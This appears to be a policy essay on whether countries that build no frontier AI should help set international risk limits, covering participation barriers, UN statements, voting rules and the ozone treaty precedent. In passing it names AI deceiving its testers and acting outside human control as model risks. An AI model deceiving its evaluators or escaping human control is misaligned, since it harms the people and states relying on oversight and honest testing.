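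China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the agreement commits the organisation to "extensive consultation and joint contribution" and to beneficial, safe and fair AI. China says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building skills and institutions in the Global South. Many governments of poorer countries want this, so their membership doesn't necessarily mean they share China's views on AI risk.

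Togo is in a better position as a founding member than it would be if it joined an organisation whose rules others wrote years ago. How much this helps Togo will depend on how the members vote, who pays the staff and whether decisions ever go against China. The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations in November, so it has no record to judge.

The G7 has been more cautious about including other countries. France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries in the AI discussions at the group's 2026 meetings, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Partners can argue for changes, but they do not help decide who is invited the next year.

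### Why an invitation is often not enough

If a meeting runs four sessions at a time, a country that sends two people can follow only half of them, and fewer if either has to leave to call the capital. A country that sends twelve can cover every session and still have people free to negotiate in the corridor, where much of the drafting happens.

Overlapping meetings make this worse. In July 2026 Geneva hosted the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society within six days. This saves poor ministries money on flights, but a delegation of two has to choose which sessions to attend. The scientific panel published its preliminary report only about a week before the Dialogue. An official who also handles telecoms and data protection would struggle to read it, consult other ministries and get a position approved in that time.

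The meetings are also held in cities far from each other. An African official who wants to follow the main talks in 2027 will have to be in New York in May for the second Dialogue and in Geneva in June for Switzerland's summit. Britain plans to make AI a central topic of its G20 presidency, Japan wants to host a summit too, and China's organisation is based in Shanghai.

Many of the people making these trips need a visa for each one. In 2018 Canada refused or delayed visas for dozens of researchers, many of them African, who were due to attend a workshop in Montreal at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Diplomats usually get visas more easily, but the specialists they want to bring may not.

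Poor states can also lose their vote in the General Assembly under Article 19 of the UN Charter, which applies to members that owe two full years of contributions. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit.

Language is a less noticed problem. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six languages, but small groups usually negotiate wording in English. A delegate from Mozambique, whose official language is Portuguese, works in a foreign language even in the formal sessions. Delegates who are still working out the previous sentence will find it hard to explain why "should consider" is much weaker than "shall ensure".

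Few governments have enough specialists either. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) found that 13 African countries, about a quarter of the continent, had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. A delegate from a country with neither may arrive without instructions. They also cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, which fits the pattern on the UN panel.

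Online meetings could help with travel costs, and people could follow the Dialogue remotely. But Okolo and Raji report that only 37% of Africans used the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide. Lack of internet access is a bigger obstacle for a village health worker with views on AI than for a ministry official.

Even a well-staffed delegation cannot check a safety claim without access to the model. Orembo (2026) explains in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that government institutes test unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with the companies. Countries outside the network have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Kenya is in the network, but Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. At the Dialogue, Costa Rica's science minister noted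 that concentrating infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about risk there.

The agenda can also keep an argument from being discussed. The organisers framed the Dialogue's safety session around interoperability, meaning how to make national rules compatible. Orembo reports that delegates therefore discussed compatibility rather than what safety is. A country that thinks the rules cover the wrong dangers gains little from making them compatible.

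These barriers tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. A country that cannot afford a third delegate usually cannot afford a testing institute either. But the barriers call for different remedies. Paying for flights, for example, would not have put the definition of safety on the agenda in Geneva.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

Underrepresented countries would not all agree even if every barrier disappeared. Just before the February vote on the panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It regretted that anyone had requested a vote and called for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in AI governance. But two members of the bloc did not support the panel, with Paraguay voting against it and Tunisia abstaining.

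The differences were clearer at the General Assembly in September, where many leaders talked about AI. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected their statements in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, and five of the statements show the range of positions.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This demand is about how the rules are made, and it is compatible with a very strict limit on AI, a very loose one or none at all, as long as Barbados can take part in the debate first.

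Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar also called for human control over AI, raised the risks of misinformation and cyberattacks, and backed China's organisation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He added that AI must not become part of an arms race, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). So Pakistan might well accept a common limit if it came with some guarantee of access. The worry about gatekeeping is reasonable, since three months earlier the US government had barred nearly all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

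Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix describe this as pushing back against a risk-first approach, which seems fair. But Tinubu also acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war, and refusing paranoia doesn't rule out accepting limits. Two years earlier, Nigeria had signed the Seoul statement on identifying thresholds for severe risks. A negotiator could read Nigeria's position as a demand to count the benefits for health, education and farming before anyone restricts a model.

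India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the "right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. India has large AI ambitions and could one day be restricted by a limit written for today's frontier developers. Its stance also fits the high trust in national regulation that Pew found among Indians.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took the position furthest from Barbados's. He objected to government control as "the power to limit what everyone else can create", promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered AI companies limited liability and tax incentives. A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is pre-emptive by definition, so it is hard to reconcile with Argentina's position.

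Of these five countries, only Barbados and Pakistan were among the 118, which may explain why they talked most about who makes the rules and who is excluded. But five speeches are too few to establish a pattern, and South Africa, a G20 member, also demanded that Africa "have a stake in shaping the rules".

Other governments wanted technology more than rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported a proposed fund to build AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa made a similar link to its own minerals. Mineral exporters have bargaining power that most of the 118 lack. Türkiye instead wanted governments to move faster towards a binding UN convention on AI.

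The submissions to the Dialogue show a similar pattern. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments may care more about catching up than about risk. Or a government without engineers or computing power may ask for those first because it cannot enforce a safety rule without them. The ranking fits both explanations, and it groups rich and poor governments together.

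The two countries that build most frontier AI also disagree. At the UN Security Council, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Governments that want a common limit therefore face opposition from the United States and have China's support in general terms.

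### Dangerous models and harmful uses

Some governments and researchers object that the talks are about the wrong risks. Orembo makes this case by distinguishing model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and what happens to people when it fails. Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention but argues that international efforts measure them far more than deployment risks.

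A credit-scoring system may shut out market traders because they have no payslips. A welfare office may cut off a family's payments automatically, with no appeal. The UN panel's preliminary report described machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". An AI system could cause all three harms without crossing a capability threshold or failing any frontier safety test.

Capability thresholds are a poor fit for the translation error. They apply when a model becomes too good at something dangerous, but the patient gets the wrong instructions because the model handles their language poorly. Stricter thresholds would not help that patient, but a minimum standard for medical translation might.

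Orembo also argues that common safety tools depend on working institutions. If a company in Denmark publicly reports that its system discriminates, journalists can write about it, a regulator can investigate and the victims can sue. In a country with a weak press, an underfunded regulator and slow courts, the same report may change nothing.

The African Union's AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, starts much closer to these problems. Okolo and Raji set out its four categories of risk:

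- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies.
- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and failures to protect personal data.
- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality, disputes over intellectual property and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include misinformation, damage to democracy and human rights, and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity.

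The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union's AI strategy, which isn't binding, sorts risks by the kind of harm. Its categories help identify which harms to consider, but they don't indicate how much of any harm is too much.

The list overlaps very little with the companies' frontier frameworks. As Okolo and Raji describe them, none of the four categories covers AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control, and the company frameworks have no threshold for e-waste or lost languages. Unequal access is the most awkward case for a negotiator because the African Union treats a lack of AI as a risk in itself, so a rule that delays a model to reduce another risk increases this one.

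There is still a good case for handling catastrophic risk separately. Bengio told the Security Council that AI acting outside human control is a danger that no state "can contain alone". A Kenyan regulator can, at least in principle, order a Kenyan bank to stop using an unfair credit score, even if the software is foreign, but it can do nothing about a model that an American or Chinese company has already released and that a criminal in a third country is using against Kenyan hospitals. International negotiations are slow and scarce, which is a reason to focus them on harms that national law cannot address.

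A narrow agenda is also easier to finish. Orembo observes that the first Dialogue had limited capacity and broad, competing agendas. Delegates with two days to discuss bioweapons, jobs, water, children and local languages will probably not agree on a number for any of them. A treaty on a few severe harms could also bring in states that would never accept foreign rules on their welfare systems.

Catastrophic risks concern poorer countries too. A country with few intensive-care beds would suffer more from an engineered epidemic than one with many, and a power grid that already fails often has less spare capacity to cope with a cyberattack. Weak institutions, which are central to Orembo's argument, also make frontier AI risks worse.

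That last point also means the two subjects can't be fully separated. In the earlier hospital example, the capability threshold depended on how often staff catch a break-in in time, which may be very different in Lilongwe and London. Analysts who use figures only from countries with good defences will set the threshold too high for countries with weaker ones, even if they care only about catastrophes.

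## Should countries that build no frontier AI help to set the limits?

Analysts who set a capability threshold have good reason to collect figures from countries like Malawi. Whether Malawi's government should also help choose the limit is a separate question. People who think it should make four main arguments, which support giving it different degrees of influence.

### Being affected by a decision

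Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. They illustrate the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to stop the project.

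The same reasoning applies to a model that finds software flaws. Releasing it changes the chance of a blackout in Malawi. Malawians have an important interest in keeping their electricity, and people should have influence over decisions that affect such interests.

The last premise is the hardest to defend. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but saw that it had strange results. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the outcomes mattered so much to them. The political theorist Robert Goodin goes further and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

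It is also unclear how much each vote should count. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to participate rests on people's interests, there is no obvious reason to give everyone an equal right. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine whether to weight votes by how much a decision affects each person. Weighting votes this way for AI would require the risk estimates that specialists cannot agree on. The weights might not favour poor countries, since Americans' jobs and savings depend heavily on what AI companies do.

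Some theorists prefer a narrower rule, under which people have a claim to influence a government only if it has authority over them. Malawians would then have a claim to influence a treaty that Malawi had to enforce at home, but not a Californian law.

Fung and Gray also describe modest versions of the all-affected principle, in which influence can mean a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review how their decisions affect outsiders. These versions are hard to object to, yet AI companies' frameworks record almost no outside input on how much risk to accept.

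### Putting other people at risk

Another argument, specifically about harm, rests on the premise that exposing people to a serious risk wrongs them unless they agree to it or there is a justification they could be expected to accept. Frontier developers expose people abroad to such risks without their agreement. The reasoning is close to that of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who tested moral principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them.

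Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would rule out almost every activity. Drivers, for example, put every pedestrian on their route at slight risk without asking permission. If any one of eight billion people could veto the release of an AI model, nobody could release one.

Justification is a more workable standard. A driver can justify the risk to pedestrians by pointing out that they use roads too, that the law limits speeds and that insurance pays for injuries. A company with a model that finds security flaws could make a similar case to a Kenyan power company if it gave the power company early access to fix its systems and paid for any damage. Its case would be much weaker to a country that got neither. So the argument for giving countries without frontier AI a say is strongest when the benefits of a release go to some countries and the risks to others.

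Protecting people from risk doesn't necessarily require giving them a vote. The upper limits on risk set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive protect workers who took no part in setting them, and an AI company could likewise keep the risk to people in other countries low without consulting their governments. But the company would then be judging for itself whether the risk was justified, and the people exposed to it need at least some way to dispute that judgment.

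### Knowing what goes wrong locally

Okolo and Raji report that many countries rely on imported AI systems that are trained on data reflecting Western conditions and often do not fit local infrastructure and practices. People who work with the systems are likely to notice the poor fit first. Outsiders assessing severe risks may need to know whether a hospital can run on paper for a week, or whether one mobile-money company handles most of a country's payments.

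The main weakness of this argument is that a research team could collect such facts without giving any government a vote. But a government may not want to tell foreigners how badly its hospitals are defended unless it gets some influence in return. Researchers also tend to ask only about dangers they have already thought of.

Local knowledge comes mixed with national interest, and this is true of powerful states as well. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the major powers describe AI risk in ways that suit them:

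- The United States emphasises existential risks from frontier models, which makes its own companies essential partners in controlling them.
- Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthiness, which extends its experience of regulating data protection.
- China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

If this is right, a group of only developer states would choose from the dangers those states find useful to discuss. Including more countries would add more interests, but it would also make it harder to present one set of interests as the scientific consensus.

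### Closing the gaps

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) suggests that the strongest argument for wider involvement is that AI rules have to be global to work. Companies tend to look for permissive jurisdictions, and criminals can move or conceal their location. Suppose 20 states require identity checks for anyone using a flaw-finding model. A company could serve the same customers from a data centre in a 21st state, and criminals from the first 20 could sign up there.

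For now, the gap is fairly small for the development of frontier models. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore who worked for the UN advisory body, also notes that computing power and model development are concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions. Rules in those jurisdictions would cover most new frontier models. Misuse is harder to contain, because running a copied model takes far less hardware than training it did. The argument for wide adherence is therefore stronger for rules on access and cybercrime than for rules on training.

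A country can also adopt a rule that others wrote. The need for wide adherence is therefore a reason for wide participation only if states comply better with rules they helped to make. That seems plausible, since a parliament is more likely to fund enforcement of a rule that addresses its own country's problems, but only experience with actual treaties can show how much difference participation makes.

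### Naím's "magic number"

The case for a small group of countries is older than the current debate about AI. In *Minilateralism* (2009), the journalist Moisés Naím described getting nearly 200 countries to agree as a "fool's errand". He used the term "minilateralism" to mean bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest impact on a problem. The political scientist Miles Kahler had coined the term in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021).

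Naím's "magic number" was the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a given problem, so it varied from one problem to another. The 20 biggest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, for example, and the G20 countries made up 85% of the world economy. The last successful global trade deal, by contrast, dated from 1994.

For frontier AI, the number of countries needed might be as low as two, the United States and China. But Naím did not always pick the most powerful countries. For HIV/AIDS, he counted the 19 countries with nearly two-thirds of the deaths, and for African poverty, both the main donors and the African countries most in need. A group chosen by his method for AI-assisted cyberattacks could include the countries with the most vulnerable hospitals and banks, so even a small group need not be limited to countries that build frontier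 AI.

Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) summarises the usual defence that an undemocratic deal on something as important as climate change is better than no deal. That is persuasive if those are the only options. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that Naím and the bloggers who responded had almost ignored legality and norms. A treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it, so a small group cannot impose duties on outsiders, but the risks it accepts can still affect them.

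### Expertise and speed

Few governments can judge the evidence about frontier AI. Okolo and Raji report that China and the United States hold about 84% of AI patents, though patents are a crude measure of expertise. Delegates who cannot tell a sound safety test from a flawed one may block a good rule, or support a bad one in return for a favour.

Expertise alone cannot settle how much risk to bear, and poorer countries could share advisers on the technical questions. Countries that build frontier AI may not be very good judges either. According to Chesterman, the US government's checks on frontier models before release were voluntary in 2026, and its benchmarking process was classified, so other governments could not tell how thorough it was. Still, a country without its own specialists would need outside advice to choose between two capability thresholds, and the adviser could have a lot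 of influence.

Large forums are also slow. States began discussing lethal autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Arguments over how to define such weapons have held up progress. If a capability threshold took that long to negotiate, it would apply to models that hardly anyone still used.

Limiting the talks on autonomous weapons to fewer states might not have helped. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy these weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even nonbinding commitments, so a meeting of only the most capable states would have left out many of the willing ones. Including more states does take more time. That is a good reason to keep frequent technical updates out of a forum of 193 states, but a weaker reason to exclude those states from a decision about acceptable risk that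 might stand for years.

### Do more members mean weaker rules?

Many political scientists have thought that agreements with more members demand less of each one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made an influential case for this in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model with eleven states, numbered from 1, the most willing to cut pollution, to 11, the least. Members vote on a single pollution level for all of them, and under simple majority voting the middle member's preferred level wins. That member is state 6 if all eleven join but state 3 if only the five keenest do, which makes the agreement much stricter. The keen states therefore do better to start alone and admit other states once those states have become more willing.

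Gilligan replied that this result depends on every member having to adopt the same level. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different greenhouse gas limits for different countries. If two states have agreed on deep cuts, a third can join with a small cut, and the first two have no reason to start polluting more.

Gilligan gives a numerical example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty, either to all the others or to all except the fifth.

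| Pollution under the treaty | All five states join | The fifth state is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The state that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the next three states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The wider treaty also achieves deeper cuts. The other three states benefit from the fifth state's cut, so they will still sign if the proposer asks them for larger cuts. But Gilligan assumes that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses. Without that assumption, the fifth state would do better to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts.

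Gilligan agrees that the trade-off can return when a single level applies to everyone, as it would under a shared risk threshold for AI. States could avoid this by taking on different duties. For example, developer states could limit what their companies release, while other states prosecute misuse and report incidents. Wide membership is therefore a more serious worry for a single threshold than for a treaty with several kinds of duty.

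Whether including more states loosens or tightens the limit also depends on which states are reluctant. With AI, the developer states may be the ones that want looser limits, whereas the original argument rests on the assumption that the states left out are less committed. Suppose two developer states would let a release add 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout, and three other states would allow only 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The median of the five is 0.05, which is stricter than either developer state wants. If the other three shared Argentina's views, adding them could loosen the limit instead. Existing surveys do not show which is more likely.

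In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, a study of actual agreements, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the idea of a trade-off between depth and participation too simple and probably misleading, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists in initial trade agreements among several states, because the members of a large group want more varied things, but expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. If AI treaties are similar, wide membership would weaken the first treaty more than later ones.

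### Governments that don't speak for their people

Giving a country a vote on AI limits does not necessarily give its people a say. A military government that shuts down the internet to stay in power could vote in the name of the people it has silenced, and it might oppose any limit that interfered with surveillance.

Excluding undemocratic governments would not give their people another representative, and those people can still lose their electricity in a cyberattack. It would also leave China, one of the two main developer states, out of a limit on frontier AI. The public doesn't elect the directors of AI companies either. Doubt about whether a government represents its people is a better reason to ask citizens directly, alongside their governments, than to leave the decision to developer states.

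### Rules that developer states reject

Most UN members could vote for a strict limit on frontier AI and change nothing, because the limit would work only if American companies obeyed it. The General Assembly appointed its AI panel over US opposition, but that panel writes reports and doesn't need those companies' compliance. Even when states agree, their commitments may not apply to companies. Chesterman points out that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

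Countries without frontier developers could still refuse AI companies access to their customers. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces a 2024 statement by leading Chinese and Western AI scientists who had met in Venice, which suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. If Malawi did this alone, it would mostly hurt itself. But a large group of countries, especially one that included the EU or India, could cost a company a lot of money.

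This kind of pressure does not affect a model that a government builds for its own use, and banning a product does not stop foreign criminals from using it. Limits on the worst risks still need the agreement of the states where developers work, but that is not a reason for those states to negotiate alone.

### Starting small and opening later

Naím answered the charge of exclusion by arguing that small agreements should be open to any country willing to follow the original group's rules. The scientists in Venice proposed a similar sequence. An international body would first bring together national AI safety authorities and make sure states adopted a minimum set of precautions. In the long run, states would have to go further to achieve "truly global governance".

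*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a mathematical model to show that a coalition can start small and grow large. In that model, narrow agreements are deeper and last longer than broad ones. The model gives some theoretical support to the idea that an AI agreement could start with a few countries and add others later, although climate agreements differ from AI agreements in many ways.

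The usual complaint is that late joiners must accept rules that others have already fixed. By the time Kenya could join, the founders might have chosen which harms to count, how to test for them and what baseline to use. If each release had added a little risk, as in the earlier blackout example, a country deciding whether to join after the tenth would face the total risk either way. Okolo and Raji see a similar pattern in the spread of EU digital rules, which push other countries to conform to frameworks that often overlook their priorities.

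How much it matters that a country was left out at the founding depends on what the founders decided. Most countries would accept an existing form for reporting AI incidents, but they might object strongly to a level of acceptable risk that others had chosen for them. The founders could promise to reopen that level when membership grows, but they would have a reason to resist, because companies cannot plan around a limit that every new member may renegotiate. Promising to review it on a fixed date would be a reasonable compromise. States could also start with a weak agreement that many countries join and strengthen it later, as Chesterman notes they did with human rights.

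### What experts said in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set the limits. The researchers came from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts, mostly from an OECD network, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

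| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

Participants rated no survey statement lower than the one about companies alone. They agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (+1.14). They wanted input from the people most affected by the risks (+1.04) and, somewhat less strongly, from the general public (+0.66). Some cautioned that both groups often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

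They were neutral (−0.02) on Starr's method, which bases limits on the risks people already seem to accept. This result is only weak evidence of whether they would use people's stated views. They moderately supported expert opinion (+0.63), limits from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59).

Of the participants who gave a location, about 61% lived in the United States (31.0%), the United Kingdom (16.4%) or France (13.8%). Experts in Lagos or Dhaka might have answered differently. The answer options also did not distinguish governments that host frontier developers from those that don't, so a participant who supported a panel could have pictured one that included Malawi or one limited to the United States and its allies.

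## By what procedures could states set a shared limit?

A broad panel of the kind those experts favoured would need rules about who can make a proposal, whose evidence counts and how many votes a decision requires. Suppose 160 states are negotiating a limit on models that find software flaws, and ten of them host frontier developers (the real number is smaller, but ten simplifies the arithmetic). The first draft would allow each release to raise the yearly chance of a long blackout in any member state by at most 0.1 percentage points. Malawi wants a limit of 0.02 and doubts that the estimates behind the draft apply to its grid, which already fails often.

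### Getting an objection into the text

Malawi first has to get its proposal onto the agenda. A treaty could require the secretariat to circulate any proposal supported by, say, five states early enough for small ministries to study it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires its secretariat to send out proposals to tighten existing limits at least six months before the meeting that will decide on them. A six-month wait is tolerable for a decision about acceptable risk, but too slow for updating the tests that developers run.

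Six countries that send two delegates each can pool them into a delegation of twelve, enough to follow several sessions at once. But the six have to agree on a position, which Barbados and Argentina, for example, probably could not do.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University plan, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) recommend online consultations, regional workshops and targets for a balanced mix of participants. They also note that the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions because the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. A travel fund would be fairly cheap, but a fund for technical advisers would probably do more for Malawi, as long as Malawi chose the adviser.

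At the evidence stage, regional seats on a scientific panel make it more likely that someone will ask about African power grids, but they don't guarantee that anyone has data. The treaty could require a separate risk estimate for each region. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues suggest in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) that where scientists disagree, regulators should rely on the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. If risk estimates for Malawi ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 percentage points, the regulator would use 0.3, and developers would have a reason to pay for better research. Someone would still have to decide which estimates are reasonable, or one alarming study could block any release.

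Drafters have a lot of power over the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, pairs a chair from a developed country with one from a developing country in its working groups. AI talks could likewise pair a chair from a state that develops AI with one from a state that doesn't. Neither chair could then drop Malawi's figure without the other noticing, but the two might still agree on wording so vague that the figure no longer mattered.

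The next step is to answer objections. In 2005 the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart popularised the term "global administrative law" for the idea that international bodies should follow the standards expected of national agencies, such as publishing drafts, hearing from those affected, giving reasons and allowing decisions to be reviewed. Under these standards, if the drafters rejected 0.02, they would have to tell Malawi why in writing. If they replied that its grid data were five years old, Malawi could send newer data or show other delegations that the reply was weak.

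This right is modest, since drafters can give a polite reason and change nothing. But it leaves a record connecting a comment to a change or a refusal, which outsiders lack when they try to judge influence from a membership list. Replying would also be a lot of work. If 150 states sent 20 comments each, the drafters would owe 3,000 replies, and companies with large legal departments would send many more comments. The treaty could promise individual replies to states and let the drafters answer everyone else in groups.

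### Counting the votes

Malawi's amendment now goes to a vote. Two developer states and 110 of the other 150 states support it, which makes 112. The remaining 48 states vote against it.

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Malawi's amendment | Fewest states that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No state objects | Fails | 1 |
| Simple majority | 81 of 160 | Passes | 80 |
| Two-thirds | 107 of 160 | Passes | 54 |
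| Double majority | 6 of the 10 developer states and 76 of the 150 others | Fails | 5 developer states, or 75 others |

Consensus lets any state block a rule it cannot accept, but in practice it protects large states better. If Malawi held out alone against 159 others, it would risk the aid it receives and its relations with other states, while the United States would risk much less.

Under a simple majority, the other states can outvote the ten developer states whenever they vote together. If they split, the developer states and 71 friendly ones could pass a very loose limit over the objections of the other 79. The two-thirds rule would prevent that, but it would not protect the developer states from Malawi's amendment, since they would need 44 allies to block it. They would probably refuse to join a treaty on those terms.

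Under a double majority, five developer states can block a limit they consider ruinously strict, and 75 of the other states can block one they consider dangerously lax. This makes the treaty easier for both groups to join, but the veto is more valuable to developer states that want no limit. If no limit exists yet, blocking every proposal lets companies carry on as before. The veto would help states such as Malawi more if the treaty began with a strict limit that stayed in force until both groups agreed to change it.

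The rule's effect also depends on which states belong to each group. If only the United States and China counted as developer states, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With ten developer states, a vote in that group would carry 15 times the weight of a vote in the group of 150. India might therefore want to count as a developer state, and the treaty would need an objective test, such as a country's computing capacity, to decide which states qualify.

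None of these rules takes account of population. For most decisions, the EU's Council does so by requiring the support of 55% of member states that together have 65% of the EU's people. Rules that count only states "present and voting" also let absences reduce the number of votes needed. If 60 of the 150 could not afford to attend, a majority of their group would be 46 votes instead of 76.

### When the limit comes up for review

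*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might relax a shared limit once AI became safer. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in its survey set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly dealt with withdrawal by a single state.

A fixed expiry date is simple and easy to verify. But if companies expect the limit to lapse, they can spend the last year preparing to expand, and opponents of the limit know when to lobby. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period and immediately setting up a new organisation to specify the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members would have time to react if a country outside the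 agreement started to catch up.

Here too, it matters whether the limit lapses or continues by default. If the limit in the example lapses after five years unless both groups renew it, five developer states can end it by voting no. If it continues until both groups agree to relax it, 75 of the other states can keep it in force after the danger has passed, even if it is delaying useful medicines. States could compromise by letting a simple majority tighten the limit for up to six months in an emergency and requiring a double majority to make the change permanent.

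### How the ozone treaty did it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. After states tightened the treaty several times, those countries had to stop almost completely by 1996.

At first, tightening the limits required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. This gave the biggest users the most power. A comparable rule for AI might count computing capacity. According to UN figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, US and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so under such a rule no tighter limit could pass if both countries opposed it.

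UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) dropped the consumption test. To pass, a vote now needs two-thirds of the parties, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment and a majority of the rest. The parties must seek consensus first, and in practice they have reached it. The voting rule still affects the bargaining, because each group knows that the other cannot outvote it.

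Such a vote binds every party, including those that voted against the change, normally six months after formal notice. But this fast procedure covers only changes to limits on chemicals already in the treaty. To control a new type of chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could copy this division. Members could vote to lower an existing threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, but each parliament would have to approve a threshold for a danger that the treaty did not yet cover.

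Voting power alone would not have brought in the large developing countries. China and India did not sign in 1987, and both wanted to sell their people refrigerators. The London deal offered them, and other developing countries with low consumption, several things:

- They could delay compliance by ten years, as long as they used no more than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year.
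- A new Multilateral Fund would pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals, on top of existing aid.
- If the money or technology failed to arrive and a country could not comply as a result, it could notify the secretariat. The other parties could not start proceedings against it for non-compliance until they had met to consider the problem.

The fund's board has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, so donors cannot decide alone how to spend the money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

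They also risked losing trade if they stayed out. The parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could escape the bans only by showing that it complied with the limits. It is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the trade bans, because the two came together.

### Where ozone and AI differ

CFCs had substitutes that kept food just as cold, and the companies that made CFCs could profit from selling them. A country that gives up a frontier model may have no equivalent. The closest substitutes are older models, or the same model with safeguards and access limited to vetted users, but neither provides the full benefit.

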